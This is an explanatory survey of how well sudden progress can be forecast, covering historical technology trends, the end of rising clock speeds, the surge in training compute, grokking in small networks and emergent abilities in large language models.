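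The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this persistence, with the same value for every technology, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones at nearly all horizons. They chose that value to fit the errors, so the match is not fully independent evidence, but a single value could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons.

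Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year, with K = 0.24. A forecaster with data on five yearly changes would expect transistors to be about 150 times cheaper in ten years. The corrected formula gives roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 27 and 800. This wide range reflects real uncertainty, and it is wider for computing than for most products because technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks. However, only four of the 53 technologies were computer or communications hardware.

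The model cannot predict a break because it assumes that μ is constant. Its error bars do allow for breaks of ordinary size and frequency, since the historical data include several. But the error bars are no wider the year before a break than at any other time, and they do not indicate whether progress will speed up or slow down.

The model is also slow to detect a break that has already happened. Suppose the logarithm of transistor prices had been falling by 0.50 a year and then began falling by only 0.25. By the simple formula, prices would typically take about five years to leave the 95% range of a forecast based on 16 yearly changes, and 14 years if the forecast were based on only five yearly changes.

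*Experience curves* relate cost to cumulative production instead of time, so forecasters could use them to anticipate faster progress if production were about to surge. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applies the same hindcasting test to them but treats future production as known, whereas a real forecaster would have to predict any surge first.

Forecasting a break in a trend requires knowing what drives the trend. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. According to Communications of the ACM, he correctly predicted that the number would grow from 64 to about 65,000 in 1975. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore separated the gains by source. Smaller components and larger chips could continue to contribute, but engineers had nearly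 run out of ways to pack components more cleverly. He therefore forecast that doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. Growth did slow, although memory chips kept doubling every 18 months.

### How common are jumps in technology?

Few computing series are long enough to show how often progress jumps, so it helps to look at other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. At that rate, it would take 100 years to get from 600 to 800. If a new invention raises the record to 800 now, only five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

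AI Impacts found 88 jumps in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or erratic data. Only ten events produced a large jump that AI Impacts judged to be a clear departure from the earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and an Egyptian pyramid. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

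None of the 38 trends tracks the speed or price of computers. The closest is the capacity of communication lines from 1840 to 2015, which never jumped by even ten years of progress at the previous rate. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 had no jump that large either. Nor did error rates in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a contest in 2012, although only two earlier years were available for comparison.

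The definition also makes jumps rare in computing because it measures them in years of progress at the previous rate, and computing improves quickly. A ten-year jump is a gain of 34% in a quantity that grows by 3% a year, but a 32-fold gain in one that doubles every two years. At the faster rate, a computer ten times as fast as its predecessor would not count as a jump, even though it would transform many fields. A hundred-year jump at that rate is a gain of about 10¹⁵-fold.

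The number of jumps also depends on the growth curve expected. The tonnage and weight of British warships show 17 jumps between 1637 and 1876 if the expected growth is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic. Expecting hyperbolic growth also shrinks the jump made by the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that people could plausibly have predicted one of the ten events. Intercontinental missiles suddenly made it possible to send a weapon across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots. An unpowered missile has to travel fast to travel far. On a flat Earth without air, one launched at 45 degrees to cover a distance R moves horizontally at

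√(gR/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 km, this is some 7,000 knots, whereas a fast airliner of 1945 managed 288. Anyone who saw the range of rockets growing quickly could have concluded that the first one to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin.

Aeroplanes had followed a similar pattern. They got faster for years but could not fly far enough to affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. In both cases the underlying progress was gradual and the jump came when a second quantity passed a threshold, so a forecaster who tracked only the record would have had no warning.

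A jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. These figures count trends rather than jumps, however, and many of the 88 jumps may have been false alarms. Grace presents the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second, rose exponentially for decades and then nearly stopped. Engineers had long known why this might happen. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to

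CV²f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink its dimensions and voltage by a factor k, then C falls to 1/k of its former value and V² to 1/k², while f can rise k-fold. Each transistor then uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many fit in the same area, the chip gets no hotter.

This works only while the voltage keeps falling. If V is constant, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per unit area grows by a factor of k², doubling each time transistors become 30% narrower. But transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and Dennard and colleagues had already noted that this behaviour does not improve as transistors shrink.

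The clearest public warning came from Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive. In February 2001 he told a conference that, on the current trend, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by 2005. The industry's 2002 roadmap still projected rapid growth in processor speeds. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Kurzweil used that roadmap to extend the trend to 2016, and that actual speeds fell far short. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor in 2004 and turned to chips with several processing cores, so the industry recognised the break in the trend almost as soon as it happened.

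Muehlhauser and Rieber date the break to 2004, while Communications of the ACM puts it around 2000, which would mean that Gelsinger's warning came too late. The later date better fits the clock speeds of Intel's fastest chips, which rose from 1 GHz in early 2000 to 3.8 GHz in late 2004 and then took about 18 years to reach 6 GHz. If the break came in 2004, the warning preceded it by about three years. Gelsinger had shown that the trend could not continue, but not what would replace it.

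The 2004 break in the clock speed trend was not visible in the price of computing. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, and *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s.

Memory chips and hard disks also departed from their long-running trends. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that memory chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, then grew more slowly from 1998 and slowed again in 2006. Hard disks got steadily cheaper for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand damaged factories and prices rose. Manufacturing difficulties might have given specialists some notice of the slowdown in memory, but nobody could have predicted the floods from past disk prices.

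### The surge in training compute

The acceleration in AI training compute had a different cause. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the compute used to train 123 notable AI systems. It doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with hardware improvements, and about every six months after that. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives a 64-fold increase and the later one about a million-fold.

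Hardware could not have improved that quickly, so most of the increase had to come from using more chips for longer. This had been possible for years, because AI researchers were using a tiny share of the world's computing power and anyone with enough money could have used more. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that graphics processors could train certain neural networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Their result showed that a leap was feasible, but it still depended on someone deciding that larger networks were worth paying for.

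AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for less than a week and won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, which gave companies a reason to pay for more computing power. Forecasts from before 2010 that give a date or rate for the surge in training compute are hard to find.

*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2019 addendum put the earlier doubling time at about two years. The 2018 analysis drew wide attention to the trend, but only about six years after the change began, counting from AlexNet.

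The delay is understandable because two years after a switch from 20-month to six-month doublings, the new trend is only about seven times above the old one, while AI systems from the same year can differ a hundredfold in compute. Analysts also disagreed about the new pace. Amodei and Hernandez estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, which means more than elevenfold growth a year, while Sevilla and colleagues estimated about six months, which means fourfold growth. Amodei and Hernandez's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that Sevilla and colleagues treated as an outlier.

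### Punctuated evolution and the personal computer

In *Major transitions in information technology* (2016), Sergi Valverde, who studies cultural evolution, defines a technological transition as a time and place in which many new kinds of device or behaviour appear together or in quick succession. Valverde proposes that the value of information systems changes suddenly when people learn how to use them, when they have accumulated a great deal of information, or when communities start to create and share information freely.

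Valverde's group calls the general pattern punctuated evolution, meaning long stable periods interrupted by rapid change. The idea builds on "punctuated equilibrium", which the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in the 1970s to describe the fossil record. Researchers often attributed the rapid changes to outside shocks such as a meteorite. The group, which now includes Eldredge, argues that the ordinary process behind small changes can also produce large ones.

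In Ellipse's *Punctuated evolution*, Valverde rejects the idea that a lone genius such as Steve Jobs caused the transition to personal computers, one of the group's examples. According to the article, Xerox researchers had working personal computers more than a decade before Jobs sold one, but did not think they could market them. Apple sold its first computer in 1976, however, three years after the Xerox Alto of 1973. The gap is more than a decade only if it is measured from the Alto to Apple's Macintosh of 1984.

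Moore mentioned home computers in his 1965 article, eleven years before Apple's first machine, but did not predict when they would arrive. By January 1983, when *Time* magazine named the computer its "Machine of the Year", the transition was obvious. Historians still disagree about when it began, and Nordhaus lists starting dates for the personal computer from 1950 to 1981.

The mechanism that Valverde's group proposes is social copying. A simple model, not the group's own, shows how copying can turn gradual change into a jump. Suppose that a fraction J of people copy others and the rest choose on merit. Each copier asks pairs of people until both members of a pair use the same product, and then adopts it. If x is the share of people who use the new product, and p is the share of independent choosers who prefer it, x settles where

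x = (1 − J)p + Jx²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

Without copying, x equals p. With J = 0.8, use of the new product rises slowly to 30% as p rises to 88%, then jumps to about 98%. The jump is a fold bifurcation, with p as the control parameter. Preferences may have changed steadily for years before the jump, with little visible effect on sales.

Valverde's group calls the point of takeoff the adoption barrier and believes it can calculate when a technology will reach it. The calculation would depend on how much people copy, how good their information is and how many people there are. This could in principle give an advance forecast, but small errors in these inputs could shift it by years. In the simple model, lowering J from 0.8 to 0.7 moves the barrier from 88% to 64%. If p rose by two percentage points a year, the forecast would shift by 12 years. The group has applied its approach to the invention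 of scissors, where the outcome was already known.

So far, other researchers have mostly used the idea of punctuated change to classify past changes. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) cites the history of programming languages, in which bursts of new languages combined parts of older ones. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* adds ship sizes as another example and cites AI Impacts, whose analysis found that the jumps in warship size disappear if one expects hyperbolic growth. If researchers can disagree about whether past data contain a jump, the label "punctuated" is little help in forecasting the next one.

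## Sudden learning in small neural networks

Researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times, save copies during training and look inside them. Some of these networks learn suddenly in almost every run, so they allow much stricter tests of forecasting than the history of computing, where events such as the invention of the transistor cannot be repeated.

### Grokking

The best-known case is grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using networks that learned arithmetic modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 = 13.

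The table of all such divisions has 9,312 entries. Power and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights (adjustable numbers) on half of them and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. On the unseen half, it made hardly any progress until step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step one million.

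During the long wait before a network generalised, nothing in the usual curves indicated that it would ever do more than memorise. When the task was computing x³ + xy² + y, no network generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In a task that involved combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the table typically took 40–50% longer for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, cutting the data from 30% to 25% of the table would make the wait five to eight times as long.

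In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on arithmetic and induced it on images, language and molecules. However, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking appears on those other kinds of data only if researchers start with weights much larger than usual. Grokking is convenient for laboratory experiments, but large models do not normally learn this way.

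### Progress before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took a network apart to find out what had happened before it grokked. The network, a transformer with one layer, had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. It turned each number a into an angle of 2πka/113, so that adding numbers became adding rotations. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it then computed

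cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which equals 1 if c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. But the network added up the results for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues used these five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump. Both are versions of the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing them raises the loss slightly while the network relies on memory, but much more once it relies on rotations.

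The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary loss curves stayed flat. The test loss fell sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, well after the rotation method had formed. In this last phase, weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, was removing the memorised answers.

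Someone who already knew the five frequencies could have seen the change begin about 8,000 epochs before the jump. But Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by studying the network after training, and a network with a different random start may use different ones. The researchers acknowledge they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task on which a partly correct solution does no better than chance. The network receives a string of n bits and must output whether the number of ones among k of them is odd or even, without being given the positions of those k bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A triple with two correct bits and one wrong one gives the right answer only half the time, the same as a triple with none correct.

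On this task, the error of most types of network stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell sharply. In a million trials, no network succeeded almost immediately, as some should have by luck if the networks were searching at random.

Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that shows what happens instead. It divides the bits into k groups, each containing one relevant bit, and multiplies k weighted sums. All weights start at 1. On average, only the weights w of the relevant bits change, and they follow

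dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3, this is again the hyperbolic growth law, with the solution w = 1/(1 − t). If each group contains 10,000 bits, the other weights have a larger combined effect than the relevant one until w reaches roughly √10,000 = 100. The table gives the resulting error.

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
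| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 7% |

The error barely changes for 97% of the time, although w grows throughout. As with the population curve, two early measurements of w would be enough to calculate when the error would fall sharply. This would be an advance forecast, but it requires knowing the equation and which weights to measure.

For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant, and it rose during the plateau. They derived it from theory but demonstrated it on networks that had already jumped, and they did not use it to predict when a jump would happen.

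### Calculating how much data is enough

In some simple models, statistical physicists can calculate when learning will succeed before anyone trains a network. Suppose a hidden rule consists of N weights, each +1 or −1. It multiplies N random inputs by these weights, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. An ideal learner considers all 2^N possible rules and rejects every one that contradicts an example.

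A candidate rule with a share d of its weights wrong gives the wrong answer on a share

ε = arccos(1 − 2d)/π

of new inputs. The chance that it survives P examples is therefore (1 − ε)^P. There are about e^(Ns) such candidates, where s = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). With α = P/N examples per weight, the expected number of survivors is

exp(N[s + α ln(1 − ε)]).

If N = 1,000 and d = 0.15, then s = 0.423 and ε = 0.253. With one example per weight, about 10⁵⁷ of these wrong rules survive. With 1.5 examples per weight, the expected number of survivors is less than one millionth. The bracket is negative for every d once α exceeds about 1.45, so only the true rule is left. This count overstates the threshold because rare sets of examples with huge numbers of survivors inflate the average. The physicist Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the transition occurs at α = 1.245.

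The learner's error declines gradually to about a quarter as α approaches the threshold, then drops to zero. This is a first-order transition, with α as the control parameter. Calculating the threshold in advance requires knowing what kind of rule is hidden. The calculation gives the amount of data needed but not the training time, because a real network cannot check all 2^N rules.

The time to grok can be calculated too in some linear models, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review. If there are fewer examples than weights, some combinations of weights have no effect on the training examples. Their random starting values then spoil the answers to new examples until weight decay removes them. Each step multiplies them by 1 − ηδ, where η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and δ the strength of the weight decay. The squared error they cause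 falls from 100 to 0.01 in about

ln(10,000)/(2ηδ)

steps. With η = 0.001, this is 4,600 steps for δ = 1 and 46,000 for δ = 0.1. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear fitting with weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds a complication. Even when a model has nearly learned the main pattern, leftovers from fitting irrelevant details can delay a given test accuracy or prevent it altogether.

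### Percolation

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, looked for a similar threshold in a small language model. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity may appear only with properties of its own class, just as a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The model is trained on some of the permitted pairs and has to infer the rest.

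Percolation theory describes how scattered links join into one large cluster. Imagine a line between an entity and a property whenever the model has seen them together. If a class has E entities and K properties, and the model has seen each possible pair with probability p, then an entity is linked to about pK properties and each property leads on to about pE further entities. The cluster keeps growing if p²EK is greater than 1, so the threshold is

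p = 1/√(EK).

One class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs, or roughly 400 pairs. Above it, a large share of the class is connected, and the model could in principle infer that an unseen pair is valid.

The number of pairs needed grows as √K, where K is the number of properties in the language, so quadrupling K should double the time to the transition. When Lubana and colleagues varied K, the transition in matching entities with descriptive properties shifted as predicted. But the time taken to learn to unscramble sentences about such properties grew as K^1.5, an eightfold increase when K quadruples, and they could not explain why. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2.

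Lubana and colleagues developed their theory after observing the transition. They had already seen that more properties delayed learning, and they tested the square-root rule on the same runs. The rule predicts how far the transition will shift, but not the step at which it will occur, and it did not carry over from matching to unscrambling.

### Singular learning theory and critical dynamics

Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs. For a given solution, it measures the volume V of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, which is lower for flatter minima. For example, if a single weight w has the loss w², the range of good settings is 2√ε wide, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the range is 2ε^(1/4)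 wide and λ is 1/4.

An idealised learner with n examples prefers the valley with the lowest free energy, approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose that a crude solution has L = 0.01 and λ = 10, while an exact one has L = 0 and λ = 50. The exact solution wins once 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, which happens at about 43,000 examples. The switch is sudden, and anyone who knew the four numbers could calculate it beforehand.

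Grokking is different because the number of examples stays fixed while training continues. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore separate which solution is preferable from when training will reach it. They derived formulas for λ in small networks and argue that grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a low λ. Their estimates of λ during training on modular addition tracked the start of generalisation, but they compared the curves after the runs, and the theory does not predict when the move will happen.

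Two other papers derived predictions before looking for evidence. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tests predictions about developmental stages on real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that networks learning by trial and error will move from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones. Such predictions cover the order of the stages but not their timing.

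*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that λ also changes at known stages in the training of small language models. So λ has detected transitions in new tasks too, but according to the survey, nobody has yet used it to predict one in advance.

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) applies physics to the signals that pass through a network. If each layer multiplies a signal by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 layers. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold. The critical point lies between these two cases, where signals neither die out nor explode. Among 80 image-recognition networks from the past decade, the more accurate ones tended to be closer to this point. Vock and Meisel also made a network more accurate at recognising handwritten digits by penalising departures from the critical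 point during training, which suggests that the link is more than a coincidence. But the 80 networks were already trained, and their accuracy had improved over years of design work, so the correlation does not predict when a network will suddenly gain an ability.

### Forecasting the jump from early training

An early attempt to predict grokking used only the training loss. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that networks whose loss oscillated in a certain way during the first 400 steps tended to generalise within 10,000 steps. The oscillations indicated whether a network would grok, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues found the pattern by comparing completed runs on arithmetic tables, so it still needed to be tested on new runs.

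Later work on timing focused on the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) fixed the norm at values between 85% and 115% of the level at which networks normally grok. The delay before generalising grew exponentially with the norm, a relationship observed in runs that had already finished. At 130%, the typical network needed about 28,000 steps, so an experimenter who stopped at 20,000 might have concluded that it would never generalise.

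*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses this idea to forecast the delay between memorisation and grokking. Its algorithm calculates the delay by comparing the size of the weights after memorisation with an estimate of their size after grokking. In 60 runs, every forecast was within a factor of two of the true delay, though 57 were too long, by about a third on average. Some error is unavoidable because the delay varies by about 19% between random starts. The runs tested new random starts but not new tasks.

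Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, did move to new tasks. The signal is the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of training steps matters. To compute it, one takes a training step on one small batch of examples and then on another, returns to the starting point, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. The defect grows with the distance between the two end points, relative to the size of the steps. It is zero where the loss landscape is flat or slopes evenly.

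Xu had already seen the defect rise before grokking in modular arithmetic. With the same alarm threshold, it also rose beforehand in 11 of the 12 networks that learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in all 15 that learned to track how deeply brackets are nested. Only one network on each task failed to grok, so these runs provide little evidence about false alarms.

Xu's formula for the lead time cannot serve as a forecast. For the command task it is

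lead time = 0.149 T^1.18,

where T is the step at which the network groks. T is the very number a forecaster wants to know, and Xu fitted the formula after the runs. If T is above about 39,000, the formula also gives a lead time longer than T, which would put the warning before the start of training. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

The strictest test so far is Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). Howe published the forecasting rules before training the test networks and counted false alarms on networks that could not acquire the ability being forecast.

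The results for grokking were mixed. In image recognition, a forecaster that combined several internal measurements typically gave 10,400 steps of warning, or 60% of the delay, on runs that were not used to fit it. But it failed when Howe changed the training method, as did a forecaster that used only the weight norm. In modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5%, because some networks that would never generalise showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to. Alarm thresholds fitted to either task did not work on the other.

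Howe had more success with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A B C A. A language model needs two attention components for this. The first attends to the previous symbol, and the second uses that information to find what followed the current symbol last time. Earlier studies of trained models had shown that the first component forms before the ability appears.

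Thirty small language models with identical settings but different random starts acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first component typically formed 975 steps earlier. Howe then fixed a rule predicting that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the component. This held for all 10 models with a wider network and sparser repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a new artificial language. An alarm based on the ordinary loss curve ranked the original 30 runs equally well, but it typically came only 50 steps before the ability appeared.

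Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In a language where looking at the previous symbol is useful for reasons other than induction, the component formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between component and ability, so a fixed interval no longer predicted when the ability would appear. A proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, fitted all the runs better. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 and tested it at a new learning rate, where it was correct all five times.

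With this rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The forecast is precise, but it comes when about five-sixths of the wait is over. The combined alarm did not go off in any of 33 models that could not learn induction, so its false alarm rate is probably below 9%.

These are true advance forecasts of an abrupt transition, and they carried over to new settings and a new language, though not to a second ability. Howe points out that most abilities that worry AI developers have no known precursor. Developers also train each of their largest models only once, without a comparison model that cannot learn the ability, so they could not directly measure false alarms.

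## Predicting the abilities of large models before they are trained

Before training a large language model, a developer can predict its loss much more reliably than its abilities. Loss, the error in predicting each token (a word or piece of a word), falls along a power law as developers increase compute, data and model size together, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about the same percentage. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this regularity with sudden gains on particular tasks. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% right and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

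A model's average loss can fall smoothly while it gains an ability suddenly, because each task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. If three-digit sums make up one token in a million, a model can go from failing almost all of them to solving almost all of them with no visible change in its average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

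They also point out that people can ask a language model about anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to try it. Every forecasting method below starts from a test of the ability, so none can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The table gives the smallest scale at which the paper reports some of these abilities.

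| Ability | Model | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

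Experts misjudged the last ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance at it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, succeeded with about eight times as much compute.

The scale at which an ability appears can also change. One method of training models to follow instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, but other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. A forecast such as "this ability needs 10²³ operations" can therefore fail because someone finds a better way to design or train models.

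These data also don't show exactly how abrupt the gains were. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% to 80% between two GPT-3 models that differ about 13-fold in compute, with no model in between.

### How much of the jump comes from the metric?

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, the answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

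| Accuracy per step | Accuracy of the whole answer | Expected score on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 90 |

Suppose each question on a 100-question test takes ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right half the time will score zero on the test about nine times out of ten, so it seems to lack the ability completely. If later models improve steadily to 90% and then 99% accuracy per step, their scores will appear to leap suddenly.

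Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported cases of abilities appearing abruptly in larger models result from how those abilities are measured. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the models improved gradually with size. When they kept the strict metric but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

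Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that was the source of many of the claimed abilities. More than 92% of the claims relied on two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

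Per-digit accuracy can still rise steeply. If the answer to a three-digit addition has three digits and mistakes are independent, GPT-3's scores imply a per-digit accuracy below 22% for the small models, 43% at 13 billion parameters and 93% at 175 billion. This rise is less abrupt than the rise in whole-answer accuracy from under 1% to 80%, but a forecaster with only the small models would have found it hard to predict.

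A common objection to smooth metrics is that users need the whole answer. A program with nine working functions and one broken one may not run. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) argues that the measure that matters in practice is often discontinuous, and changing the metric does not change when a model becomes useful or dangerous. A smooth metric can help predict that moment only if the metric itself is forecast precisely. If a forecaster expects 97% accuracy per step and the model reaches 95%, it will complete 60% of ten-step tasks instead of 74%.

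Some jumps also appear under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test using two continuous metrics, the probability a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. Both metrics, like ordinary accuracy, began to improve only once loss fell below a threshold. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

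The recent survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp transitions but not all, since researchers have also seen them in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) questions claims of emergence for a different reason. These claims assume that the model did not rely on memorised training data or other shortcuts, and nobody has conclusively verified this.

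The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that loss on six emergent tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, but they said this did not enable them to predict when the scores would rise.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

OpenAI made the best-known prediction of this kind for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers predicted how often the model would solve a selection of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. They assumed that

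−log(pass rate), averaged over the problems, = αC^(−k),

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. Suppose the left side is 4 for a small model and falls by 40% with each tenfold increase in compute. It then goes through 4, 2.4, 1.44 and 0.86, which correspond to pass rates of about 2%, 9%, 24% and 42%. The pass rate seems to take off, but its logarithm follows a simple power law that small models can reveal.

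The method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Letting a model try each problem many times can reveal rare successes. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) also used finer-grained measurement of this kind.

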